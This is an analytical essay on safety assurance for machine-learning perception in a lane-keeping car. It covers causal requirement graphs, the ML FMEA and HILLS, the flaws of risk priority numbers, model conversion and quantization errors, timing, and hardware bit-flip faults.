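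A hazard with no requirement below it points to something missing from the specification. Tracing upward from the requirements is also useful, because a requirement with no hazard above it may be unnecessary or may protect against a hazard that nobody has listed.

The same missed marking can be harmless or dangerous depending on the road, the traffic and the controller. Errors in neighbouring frames are related, so the engineers cannot treat frames as independent trials. If a particular input always makes the model fail, the failure lasts as long as the input does, and a low average probability of failure does not make that acceptable. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore require developers to eliminate such failures, and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals one they can reproduce.

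### Intent lost in refinement, metrics and thresholds

The last two steps of the procedure reveal problems even in this careful example. At the perception level, 0.66 metres is a maximum for any long run of frames. At the model level it becomes a limit on an average, so a few errors can be very large if the rest are small. The units are also wrong. Squared errors are measured in square metres, and a mean squared error of 0.66 square metres allows an error of 0.81 metres in every frame (0.81² ≈ 0.66). A limit consistent with 0.66 metres would be about 0.44 square metres, but it would still apply only to the average.

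The accuracy threshold is harder to judge. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of cases, an accuracy of 0.973. They then lower the threshold to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, citing protective measures elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation. The architecture could justify a lower threshold, because the lane tracker can bridge short gaps, but the safety case would have to show how much lower it can be. Validation results are a weaker reason, because a requirement lowered to match what the model achieved only describes the model.

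The 2.7% figure needs checking. It comes from a formula in which the chance of failure grows by 5% per frame and must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 frames. On the most direct reading, the first frame's probability is multiplied by 1.05¹⁴³, or about 1,070, so its limit would be about 6 × 10⁻¹³, not 0.027. Shahbeigi and colleagues defer the full derivations to later work, and anyone reusing the threshold would need them. Specialists in ML safety requirements wrote this example, so an ordinary project team can expect similar problems in its own specification.

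The wording of a requirement, like its numbers, can fail to capture the intent. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns the system-level task of identifying a pedestrian into a requirement that "all bounding boxes produced" be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. This is reasonable as one requirement among several, but a detector that never produced a box would meet it, so another requirement is needed to limit missed pedestrians.

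The survey reaches a similar conclusion about standard metrics, citing work in which high recall did not directly imply safe operation, nor low recall unsafe operation. It also cites a proposal to make such scores more conservative by accounting for the sample size, the dataset's coverage and how well the model's confidence matches its results. These adjustments would help with a score based on too few wet nights, but not with one that measured the wrong thing.

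### A causal graph for roadworks

Lists of conditions rarely show how one condition brings about another. A causal graph does, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrows may not form a loop. Here is a small graph for lane keeping:

```
           Roadworks
           /       \
          v         v
  Old markings    Lighting
          \         /
           v       v
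         Lane estimate
```

Roadworks leave old markings visible beside the new ones. They also change the lighting, because crews set up bright lamps at night. Both the old markings and the lighting affect the estimate. With *R* for roadworks, *M* for old markings, *L* for lighting and *E* for the estimate, the graph corresponds to

p(R, M, L, E) = p(R) · p(M | R) · p(L | R) · p(E | M, L)

Each factor describes one mechanism, so a team can add mechanisms one at a time. If the team filled in actual probabilities, the graph would become a Bayesian network. The graph is useful even without them, because the last factor shows that the estimate depends on markings and lighting together. A specification with separate requirements for old markings and for darkness could miss a dangerous combination of the two.

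The graph also shows how test results can mislead. Old markings are connected to the estimate by a direct arrow and by a second path that goes back to roadworks and then through lighting. If most test drives at roadworks take place under lamps, the results mix the effect of the old markings with the effect of the lamps. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test frames with old markings are lit, and 1% of them have bad estimates. The other 100 are unlit, and 40% of those have bad estimates. The overall rate is 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%, which passes a limit of 5%. On a route where half of the frames with old markings are unlit, the rate would be 20.5%.

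Engineers can separate the two effects by holding the lighting constant. This leads to the missing requirement: *where old markings remain visible at roadworks, the component shall keep its distance to the boundary in force within the tolerance in daylight, under work lamps and in unlit darkness, with a separate result for each.* The rules for choosing which variables to hold constant are called d-separation, and software can apply them.

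Holding the wrong variable constant can also make unrelated conditions appear linked. *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rain and a poor road surface, which are unrelated but both lengthen braking distances. Among cars that took a long distance to stop, rain makes a poor surface less likely, because the rain already explains the long distance. Similarly, engineers who study only the recordings in which the lane estimate failed can find links between conditions that are unrelated on the road.

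*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) extends this kind of graph to the whole set of circumstances in which a system can operate safely. Its models cover the environment, the context and the system's internal state, and combine causal dependencies with probabilities and logical constraints in a form that a computer can check. The aim is to close the semantic gap in system safety requirements and to use the same kind of model for hazard analysis and for monitoring in operation. Such models may narrow the gap rather than close it, since they include only the conditions that somebody has put into them.

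*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why prediction is not enough for a safety case. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety case has to establish how deteriorating visibility itself affects safety. At roadworks, a model might learn that bright lamps go with temporary lines, but the engineers need to know what it will do when the crew switches the lamps off.

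### Testing the method on an arc detector

Heyn and colleagues tested whether requirements derived from a causal graph lead to a better model. They worked with Siemens on a detector for series arcs, which are electrical discharges across a gap in a circuit and can start fires. In workshops, company staff and researchers drew the graph in four steps. They identified separate mechanisms, connected them, looked for misleading paths, and checked that the result had no loops, fitted the data and relied only on variables the system could observe.

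The graph showed that the electrical load affects both the arc and the current that the detector measures. The existing training data came from a test bench with a plain resistor as its load, so it included no varying loads. The team derived a requirement to include them. The detector cannot measure the load in use, so the team also required that the model receive the current's frequency spectrum as a substitute.

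Heyn and colleagues trained four versions of the model, ten times each, using old or new data with or without the spectrum. They tested each version on 5,539 samples from a circuit with an added inductor, which was not in any of the training data. Accuracy was 0.822 with the old data and no spectrum, and 0.889 with the new data and the spectrum. Adding the spectrum to the old data lowered accuracy to 0.809. That fits the graph, because the old data contained no varying load that the spectrum could help detect.

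The safety result is less clear. Heyn and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of arcs detected, rose from 0.789 to 0.887, while specificity, the share of arc-free samples correctly passed, fell from 0.925 to 0.893. They conclude that the new model misses fewer arcs but raises more false alarms. However, the two measures appear to be swapped. The test data contained three arc-free samples for every arc, so the old model's accuracy should be 0.891 (0.25 × 0.789 + 0.75 × 0.925). The reported accuracy is 0.822, which matches the calculation if the measures are switched. In that case, the new model raises far fewer false alarms but makes the dangerous error more often, missing about 107 arcs in every thousand, up from 75.

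The gain in overall accuracy holds either way, although the test favoured the method by changing the load, the variable singled out in the graph. The experiment also had no comparison team writing requirements without a graph. It is good evidence that varied loads improve the detector, but it gives less support to the claim that engineers need a causal graph to think of varying the load.

### Blind spots in the graph

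A graph leaves out any cause that the people drawing it don't think of. If nobody in the workshop has heard of wet tar seams, the graph will have no node for them, and no requirement will follow. Heyn and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such hidden causes, and add that experts can be overconfident and tend to favour the first explanation that comes to mind.

Their main reply is that a graph makes predictions that data can contradict. An earlier paper, *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025), gives an example from a detector for cooling faults in electric motors. Its graph implies that a motor's vibration should be unrelated to the surrounding temperature, so a monitor could raise an alarm if the two became correlated. The roadworks graph likewise implies that roadworks with old markings are no more likely to have lamps than those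 without old markings. If records show otherwise, the graph is missing a cause, perhaps the duration of the work, since long-running sites may get both better lamps and more thorough removal of old lines.

This reply only partly succeeds. Different graphs can fit the same data, and nobody can test a prediction about an unrecorded condition. Heyn and colleagues suggest calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusions, but leave that to future research. The 2025 paper also leaves open how a team can tell when a graph contains enough knowledge.

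Suggestions from outside the team may help it find causes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large general-purpose AI models to draft candidate requirements and scenarios from sources such as regulations and incident reports, subject to consistency checks and human review. Such a model might well find a mention of tar seams in an accident report that the lane-keeping team had never read. Other people can contribute too, because a graph is much easier to inspect than a training set. A road worker looking at the four nodes above could point out that rain is missing, which would be hard to notice in 50,000 images.

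## Finding causes in the data and training

Suppose the engineers have corrected the specification so that it requires the ML component to measure the distance to the boundary in force, even at roadworks. The model is trained using images, labels and a formula for scoring errors, rather than the written requirement, so a mistake in any of these three can still leave it with a performance insufficiency.

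### From the first images to the final test

If the developers film few roadworks when collecting images, the model has few examples from which to learn that a temporary yellow line overrides a white one. It measures to the old white line instead, and its distance estimate stays steady but about a metre too large for as long as that line is visible. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of such a gap. Either nobody requested the images, or the collected images did not match the request. Analysts need to know which happened, because driving more to collect images will not fix an incomplete request.

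Labelling errors are harder to notice because the test labels usually contain them too. For example, if labellers click on the far edge of the left-hand line but the requirement refers to the near edge, and the paint is 0.15 metres wide (all lane-keeping numbers here are illustrative), the model learns to overestimate the distance by 0.15 metres. That is more than the 0.10-metre tolerance. The car drives too far to the left on every road, yet the test score is excellent because the test labels have the same offset.

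Next, the developers split the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing models and a test set for the final check. At 25 frames per second, neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the developers assign frames at random, nearly every test image has a near-copy in the training set, so a model that has memorised stretches of road scores well but makes much larger errors on an unfamiliar motorway. Keeping each drive within one set prevents most of this duplication, though two drives along the same road can still put similar images in different sets.

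Training adjusts the model to minimise an objective function, which converts each error into a penalty. A common choice squares the error, which can lead the model to place a boundary where there is no paint. Suppose two lines at roadworks lie 0.5 and 1.5 metres to the left of the tyre, the images contain no clear clue as to which is in force, and each line is labelled as the boundary half the time. An estimate of either 0.5 or 1.5 metres has an average squared error of 0.5, but an estimate of 1.0 metre has only 0.25, so training favours a boundary halfway between the lines.

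The model can also learn a pattern that holds in the training images but not on every road. If nearly all the motorways in the training set have a crash barrier one metre beyond the left line, the model may rely on the barrier as well as the paint. Its estimates will be good until the barrier ends or moves further from the line, and then they will jump. Burton adds that a single model can fit its examples too closely (overfit) in some parts of the operational design domain and underfit in others.

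Developers usually train many candidate models and keep the one that scores best, but that model may have scored well by luck. Suppose 50 candidates each have an 80% chance of handling any one roadworks clip correctly, and the validation set contains ten such clips. If the results are independent, each candidate has an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so about five will have a perfect record. Whichever of these the developers choose will still fail about one in five new clips.

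The final test will miss these problems if the test set has the same gaps as the training set. For example, a test set without old markings gives no information about how the model handles them, so the problem first appears when a car drifts at roadworks.

Errors in splitting, selection and testing mostly allow a model that produces the bad estimate to reach the car, rather than causing the estimate themselves. An analyst who starts from a wrong output and looks only for what produced it will therefore miss these errors.

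### Burton's causal model

Burton's causal model gives each part of such an account a separate place. For the old markings, it would run as follows:

1. *Cause:* few training images show old and new markings side by side.
2. *Insufficiency:* the trained model cannot reliably tell which marking is in force.
3. *Triggering condition:* the car enters roadworks where the old line is still visible.
4. *Error:* the model's estimate is a metre too large.
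5. *Failure:* post-processing accepts the estimate because it is steady and plausible, and the component's output can now take the car out of its lane.

Under ISO/PAS 8800's classification, this cause is a data problem. Burton's examples of causes also include limits in the model's architecture and "ontological uncertainty", meaning insufficient knowledge of what the inputs may contain.

The insufficiency and its cause need separate entries because an analyst who recorded only the insufficiency would have no basis for choosing a remedy. In Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector, "lack of generalisation" appears in several rows of the table. Where the cause is underspecification, the remedy is a balanced training set. Where the cause is a shift in the data after deployment, the table gives no design-time remedy, only a check during operation for inputs unlike the training data.

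If the engineers exclude roadworks from the operational design domain, they remove the triggering condition, but the insufficiency remains in the model and will cause trouble again if somebody later extends the domain to cover roadworks. A team using Burton's table should therefore add a column for triggering conditions, which the causal model includes but the table omits.

Burton writes *M_M* for the trained model and *M_S* for the ML system, which includes post-processing. The contract between assumptions *A* and guarantee *G* applies to *M_S*, because post-processing may correct a bad estimate. The measured failure rate is the share of test inputs that satisfy the assumptions but break the guarantee:

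λ = #{i : A(i) ∧ ¬G(i, M_S(i))} / #{i : A(i)}

The system is acceptable if 1 − λ exceeds an agreed criterion, *AC*. This count treats all inputs as equally likely, so the measured rate is too low if the test set contains too few difficult inputs. The roadworks tests that took place mostly under lamps can mislead in the same way.

Burton therefore adds a pair of conditions for each property *k* that could lead to dangerous errors:

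E_k(S_k, M_M) ≥ VT_k and OT_k(S_k, M_M) ≥ DC_k

*E_k* is a result measured on a sample of inputs *S_k*, and *VT_k* is its target. *OT_k* is the share of errors of that kind that are detected by measures used during operation, and *DC_k* is the share those measures must detect. If all the pairs hold, the engineers infer that the whole system meets *AC*. This is an inductive inference rather than a proof, and Burton calls it a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible.

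Treating each kind of error separately helps avoid overestimating how many errors a check catches. Suppose a lane-keeping model stays within tolerance in 99% of roadworks clips, and a comparison with a stored map catches 90% of bad estimates across all roads. Multiplying the 1% error rate by the 10% miss rate gives an undetected error in 0.1% of roadworks clips. But if the model wrongly follows the old lane line, a map drawn before the roadworks began will agree with it, so the check may catch almost none of these errors.

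Burton also tells analysts to record exacerbating factors, such as scarce data, which make the safety measures less effective. If the country has few roadworks with old markings each month, collecting more images may be the right remedy but take a year.

### Where the insufficiencies come from

Having too few images explains why a model performs badly, but not why a well-funded team would end up with too few. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) trace insufficiencies to complexity and the uncertainty it produces. The environment is too varied to model completely, sensors observe it imperfectly, and the system interprets those observations using models that may be incomplete. At roadworks, these three sources of uncertainty could be a half-removed lane marking, glare on the lens and a network trained mostly on ordinary lanes.

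They also describe the concept of a pedestrian as emergent relative to the pixel values that make up an image. The same is true of a lane boundary. A pixel's brightness alone doesn't determine whether it is part of the boundary in force, because that depends on other lines, cones and traffic rules. This helps explain why developers cannot simply list the visual features they need to collect.

The most useful part for a cause analysis is a hierarchy of uncertainty that Burton and Herd take from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is randomness in the world, level 2 concerns statistical confidence, and level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete. At level 4, nobody can assume knowledge of how the system under study is structured. If a lane-keeping model passes 300 independent roadworks clips without an error, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such clips is below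 about 1%, and more error-free clips would lower that figure (level 2). But if one contractor laid out all 300 sites, the evidence is incomplete, and more clips from the same contractor will not help (level 3). If nobody on the team knows that wet tar seams can look like paint, the team will not know to collect clips of them (level 4).

"Insufficient data" covers at least three different causes, and a larger dataset reliably fixes only one of them. Analysts can't tell from the hierarchy which cause applies, so they also need to find out where the images came from.

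### FMEA and its machine-learning version

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that engineers fill in row by row. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration* sets out the generic procedure (2025) in six steps:

1. Identify what the system has to do and break this down into functions.
2. For each component or function, list the ways it could fail, such as a bearing that cracks.
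3. Find the causes of each failure mode.
4. Work out the effects, both locally and on the wider system.
5. Score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it.
6. Propose actions.

A process FMEA applies the same table to the steps of making something instead of to its parts. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply it to ML development, which they divide into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment. They list possible failures and known mitigations for each step, and a team can use guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to find more failures. The template is already filled in, so a team can start by deleting what does not apply.

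A ready-made list of causes and mitigations saves time but needs checking. The suggested mitigation for choosing the wrong algorithm, for example, is to optimise the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. But a better learning rate will not help a lane-keeping network that processes single frames if the task requires several. In 2025 the method also lacked a worked demonstration, which Schmitt and colleagues listed as future work.

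In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) report applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, and add two steps to the process. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. For lane keeping, the team would use this step to record unintended lane departure and the tolerance of 0.10 metres for half a second. Without it, a team could complete all eleven original steps without considering lane departure. The change partly answers Khlaaf's objection that FMEA looks at parts rather than at the behaviour of the whole system.

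The new "Step 5" covers constructing ground truth or reward signals. The 2025 version had no separate step for labelling, so the far-edge error described above had no obvious row. Reward signals take the place of ground truth when a model learns by trial and error. If a walking robot is rewarded only for speed, for example, training may favour a gait that is fast but prone to falls.

The two applications are good evidence that teams can use the method on real products. Testing whether it helps experienced teams find causes they would otherwise miss would require comparing teams with and without the table.

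Here is a complete row for the old markings. It has more fields than a standard FMEA, because it keeps Burton's distinctions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Development step | Request for data |
| Process error | "Too little": the request covers 50,000 motorway images but sets no minimum for roads with old markings |
| Reason for the error | The team wrote the request before the roadworks requirement existed |
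| Insufficiency in the model | Cannot reliably tell an old marking from the boundary in force |
| Triggering condition | An old white line remains visible beside a temporary one |
| Component failure | Estimate about 1 metre too large for more than 0.5 seconds |
| Effect on the car | Unintended lane departure |
| Current control | Check on the total number of images |
| Severity | 9: possible fatal collision |
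| Occurrence | 4: occasional |
| Detection | 6: the test set contains only 40 such images |
| Action | Collect images from 200 roadworks in daylight, under lamps and in darkness; reserve 50 sites for testing |
| Owner | Head of data collection |
| Evidence for closing the row | Separate test results for each lighting condition |

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The traditional way to rank the rows is to multiply the three scores, each from 1 to 10, into a risk priority number. A high detection score means the team is unlikely to notice the problem. The row above gets 9 × 4 × 6 = 216. So does a row with a 6 in every column, such as one in which the distance estimate flickers and the function keeps handing control back to an irritated driver. Thirteen combinations of scores give 216, including severity 3 with occurrence 8 and detection 9.

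Quality Digest gives a starker example of two failures whose scores both multiply to 240. The first scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and can kill a customer whenever a defect escapes inspection. The second scores 3, 8 and 10, and can only annoy a customer. The older practice therefore required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

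A more basic problem than ties is that the scores are ordinal, which means they put things in order without fixing the distance between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that multiplication is not defined on such scales, and that the severity scale, which runs from annoyance to loss of safety, joins four different kinds of effect. Changing the numbers while keeping their order can reverse the ranking of two risks, even though the risks themselves have not changed. If 4, 6 and 9 become 10, 20 and 90, the old-markings row scores 18,000 and the three sixes score 8,000. If they become 2, 8 and 9, the results are 144 and 512.

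The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses FMEA in radiotherapy, acknowledges that the same objection rules out averaging several raters' scores. It also concludes that the product is not a reliable way to set priorities.

In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the product of the three scores with a table called Action Priority. The table assigns each of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores a high, medium or low priority (Gray, 2019, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*). It gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection, so it can rank the old markings above the three sixes. For a high priority, the team must find suitable actions, improve its controls or make the failure less likely (Pharmaceutical Online, *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority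 Number*).

A risk matrix is a simpler method that plots severity against likelihood and marks each cell as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of reduction as far as is practicable. Because the matrix leaves out detection, a good inspection can't disguise a severe hazard, but the team still has to decide where each category begins. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* finds the same ambiguity about category boundaries in the ISO 26262 risk assessment, particularly in how often a vehicle is exposed to a situation.

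Multiplying quantities to estimate risk is legitimate when they are real measurements. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. They warn that most AI agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and an average can hide those few.

Teams often cannot assign a probability to a cause in the learning stage. A factory can count defects per thousand parts, but a team writes a data request only once, so an occurrence score of 4 does not correspond to any frequency. The team could instead score how often the car will meet old markings, which is measurable but is a different quantity. The 2026 version of the ML FMEA includes its own scoring criteria because the traditional ones proved ambiguous for ML development. Whatever scale the team uses, it should write down what occurrence refers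 to. For the old markings, Action Priority with that definition attached seems the best choice because it is meant for deciding what to work on next, not for measuring risk.

### HILLS: guide words at three levels

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with failures that someone can already name. In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for new ones by combining guide words with the properties of each part of a system. For instance, combining the guide word "no" with the property "flow" leads the team to ask what would happen if nothing came through a pipe.

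HILLS, the method described in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applies this search to the whole system, the ML lifecycle and the inside of the model. Qi, Conmy and colleagues redefine some guide words, so that "less" means a smaller amount of data and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They also add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (altered by an attacker) and "incapable" (impossible to label).

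They tried HILLS on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and enter it. Its camera images go to a YOLO object detector, which locates the dock so that other software can plan a path. The analysis covers only this perception chain, divided into eleven nodes. One finding from each level shows how the search works:

| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
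| System | No action on the data flow from camera to classifier | Erratic path, as the current pushes the vehicle | No data from the sensor | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| ML lifecycle | Wrong label | Low accuracy | A labeller's mistake | Sanity check of the labels |
| Inner ML | Wrong extraction of features | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | A different type of pooling |

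Qi and colleagues use the term "latent hazards" for the consequences at the two lower levels, because a wrong label cannot damage a vehicle until a model trained on it controls something.

The method would suit the lane-keeping car well at the lifecycle level. Applying "less" to data collection identifies the missing images of old markings. Applying "part of" to the labelling instructions could reveal that they contain no rule for choosing between two lines. The method looks less useful at the inner level. A badly set pooling layer may well lose detail, but the analysis can't show whether that detail is a thin temporary line or a cloud.

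Linking the levels is also difficult. HILLS suggests looking for a causal connection wherever the same guide word appears twice, as in "no action" and "no localisation". Qi and colleagues admit that experts may choose different words for the same problem, so this works only in the ideal case. They also sketch a Bayesian network to connect the levels, but its probabilities are illustrative, and they call its practical use an open challenge. Their assumption that remedies are easier at higher levels creates another risk, because it allows a team to stop before it reaches the model's interior. For the lane-keeping car, a team that stops at the system level might rely on the map check, even though an old map contains the same wrong line.

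### Keeping component failures and process errors apart

Safety engineers sometimes complain, with reason, that lists of ML failure modes mix failures of the finished component with errors made while developing it. The 2025 ML FMEA template has a column for failure modes of the ML model, but its entries include development errors such as "insufficient data processing". The accompanying text calls poor handling of missing values a potential failure, while the template lists it as a cause. The lifecycle table in HILLS lists a badly chosen hyperparameter alongside a sensor that breaks down at sea.

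Pan and colleagues use a table with separate columns for failure modes, typical causes, detection signals and controls, which is a clear improvement. For example, it lists overconfidence as a failure mode, a mismatched objective as a cause and high-confidence errors as a signal. But separate columns do not guarantee that entries are classified correctly. The table also lists distribution drift as a failure mode, although drift is a change in the inputs, and a model may still work well after it.

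A practical test is to ask where somebody would look to find the problem. A component failure appears in the output when the finished component runs. A process error appears in the project's records, such as its data requests, labels, scripts and decisions. Some familiar entries are neither:

| Entry | Kind |
|---|---|
| The estimate is 1 metre too large for two seconds | Component failure |
| The data request omitted old markings | Process error |
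| The test set came from the same drives as the training set | Process error that hides a failure |
| The model is overfitted | Insufficiency |
| The road is wet and dark | Triggering condition |

The team can then keep one table for process errors and another for component failures, with numbered links between them. One error may lead to many failures. The missing images could produce an estimate measured from the old line, an estimate halfway between two lines, or one that jumps from line to line. The first of these failures could also result from bad labels, alone or combined with the missing images. A single mixed list would count some of these problems twice and make it harder to see that one correction might deal with several.

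Severity belongs in the component table, because the danger of an incomplete data request depends entirely on what the model then does. The two kinds of entry also need different evidence to close. The team can close the process error once the new images are in the training set. The missing images may not have been the only cause of the component failure, so the team should keep that entry open until tests at unfamiliar roadworks show that the retrained model measures to the right line.

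## Finding causes in implementation and operation

Suppose the retrained model now measures to the right line at every test site when it runs on the developers' computers, using images that their own scripts have cropped and resized. Before the model can run in a car, engineers convert it to another format, usually reduce the precision of its numbers, and connect it to a camera and a controller. Any of these steps can change the distance estimate, and tests of the original model will not reveal the change.

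### Conversion and reduced precision

Developers usually train a model with 32-bit floating-point numbers, but many car chips run models faster with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. A conversion tool first runs sample images through the model to find the ranges of its numbers, which is called calibration. It then divides each range into equal steps and rounds every number to the nearest step.

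In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) compared the decisions of converted models with those of the originals, testing four image classifiers on 7,854 images and one text classifier on 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. Of the 14 main 8-bit conversions of image models, ten failed the study's test for unchanged accuracy. The other four passed, but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. In one of them, accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because the conversion corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Two builds of that conversion, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed on 3.4% of the test images. A team that recalibrates a model therefore needs to check it again.

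Running the same inputs through both versions and comparing the outputs one by one reveals these changes. Rane found that the 200 images on which the original model came closest to a tie between two classes exposed all 40 versions of the image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, while 200 random images exposed 95% of them. The lane-keeping model estimates a distance rather than choosing a class, so its team could instead select frames with two candidate lines and compare the estimates in metres.

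The processor can also affect a model's output. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit classifier with identical rounding steps on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 test images, while pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. With the 32-bit version, every pair measured agreed on all 1,000. Shin tested only one unit of each device, but the result suggests a problem for cars that run the model on two different chips to detect faults. The chips may disagree when neither is faulty, and if engineers loosen the comparison to avoid false alarms, it will miss more real faults.

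Some model conversions fail completely without an error message. On a Qualcomm accelerator, Shin's classifier fell from 75% accuracy to 0.5% because the chip's software ignored the supplied rounding steps. In *FieldRT* (2026), the build of a 16-bit version of a model succeeded, but that version produced infinite or undefined values on real inputs. Running a few known images on the target device would reveal either problem.

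A frame-by-frame comparison can still miss errors that build up as the car moves. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) describes a converted robot-control model that never completed a task, even though its individual outputs had a similarity of about 0.98 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Another converted model completed 33% of one set of tasks, compared with 57% for the original, but matched the original on a second set. The lane-keeping team should therefore also test the converted model by letting it steer in simulation.

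### Pre-processing and camera mounting

Pre-processing can matter more than numerical precision. In Shin's tests, resizing and cropping the images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of 8-bit conversion. In the lane-keeping car, the training scripts might crop each image around its centre while the car's software crops it five pixels further left. If a pixel covers 0.02 metres of road (all lane-keeping numbers here are illustrative), the estimate shifts by 0.10 metres. Engineers can find such a difference by running one raw camera frame through both versions of the code and subtracting the resulting images pixel by pixel.

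Analysts may never look at this code. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* points out that many pre-processing units, AI accelerators and data pipelines are rated "quality management", which means the functional safety analysis gave them no safety requirements. Teams often leave such parts out of later safety analysis.

A badly mounted camera would pass the pixel comparison, because both versions of the code would process the same misaligned image. If the camera points half a degree to one side, a marking ten metres ahead appears about 0.09 metres from its true position. To check the mounting, a tester can park the car between lines painted at measured distances and compare those distances with the system's estimates.

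### Timing

Every estimate describes where the car was when the camera took the picture. If processing takes longer than the designers assumed, the controller acts on an accurate estimate of an old position.

Reduced precision usually saves time, but on two of the four general-purpose processors that Shin compared, the 8-bit model took 1.65 and 1.76 times as long as the 32-bit one. Those processors lacked an instruction for multiplying and adding small integers quickly. In another case, a missing library caused the software to run a model on the general-purpose processor instead of the graphics processor, so each image took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41, again with no error.

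Engineers can measure the delay by time-stamping each frame when the camera takes it and recording the frame's age when the controller uses the resulting estimate. They need to do this on the production hardware with all the car's other software running, and look at the longest delays as well as the average.

### Two acceptable errors that add up

Suppose the component stores distances from 0 to 40 metres in 8 bits. Each step is 40 ÷ 255, or about 0.16 metres, so rounding can change the estimate by up to 0.08 metres.

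Suppose also that processing takes 0.1 seconds longer than planned. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres in that extra time. If a gust has turned it one degree towards the left line, it ends up 3 × sin 1°, or about 0.05 metres, closer to the line than estimated.

Each error is within the 0.10-metre tolerance, so the engineer who checks the conversion and the engineer who checks the timing could both approve their part, even though the errors together reach 0.13 metres.

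The tolerance also has a time limit of half a second. At this angle the car crosses a whole rounding step in 0.3 seconds, so the rounding error soon changes direction, and the total exceeds 0.10 metres for only a frame or two at a time. The combination is therefore worth testing, but the sum doesn't prove the car will leave its lane. Replaying recorded drives through the complete chain would show how long the combined error lasts, including any contribution from the camera's mounting.

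Smoothing the estimate over five frames would reduce the rounding error but would add a delay of two frames, or 0.08 seconds. Shortening the range would be better. Shin explains that a common calibration method sets the range from the largest value in the calibration data, so one odd image can make every step coarser. A range of 4 metres is enough for lane keeping and would keep the rounding error below 0.01 metres.

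### Hardware faults in weights and intermediate values

Hardware can also corrupt a correctly converted model while it runs. *AFarePart* (2025) distinguishes faults in weights, the stored numbers that training produces, from faults in activations, the intermediate values that the model calculates for each input. Memory corruption can flip bits in the weights, and a voltage dip can flip bits in the activations. A corrupted weight can affect every frame until the software reloads the model, while a brief activation fault usually affects only one frame, which the lane-keeping tolerance allows.

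Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, corrupted the weights of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it in simulation. They flipped two bits at a time because common error-correcting memory can correct one flipped bit but not two. They ran five types of fault 20 times in each of four traffic scenarios, for 400 drives in all. The car left its lane in 1% of drives when they chose the bits at random, the same as with no fault. It left its lane in 68% when they searched for the most harmful bits, and in 76% when they also chose the most dangerous moment to flip them.

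Those high percentages show that random testing can miss harmful faults, since the system has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits. They do not estimate the risk from cosmic rays, which do not selectively flip the most harmful bits. The usual error-correcting code can detect two flipped bits in the same memory word but cannot repair them. If the car hands control back to the driver when this happens, it may avoid much of the danger, so analysts should check how the software responds to the memory's error signal.

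In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested real hardware in a proton beam. Their accelerator repeatedly classified ten images, none of which showed a bird. In one run it gave 61 correct answers and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, until a scheduled reload ended the observation. The answers still arrived every 23 or 24 milliseconds, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal. The beam was far more intense than natural radiation on a road, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a car. But at 25 frames per second, an estimate frozen for 39 frames would last about 1.6 seconds, three times the lane-keeping limit.

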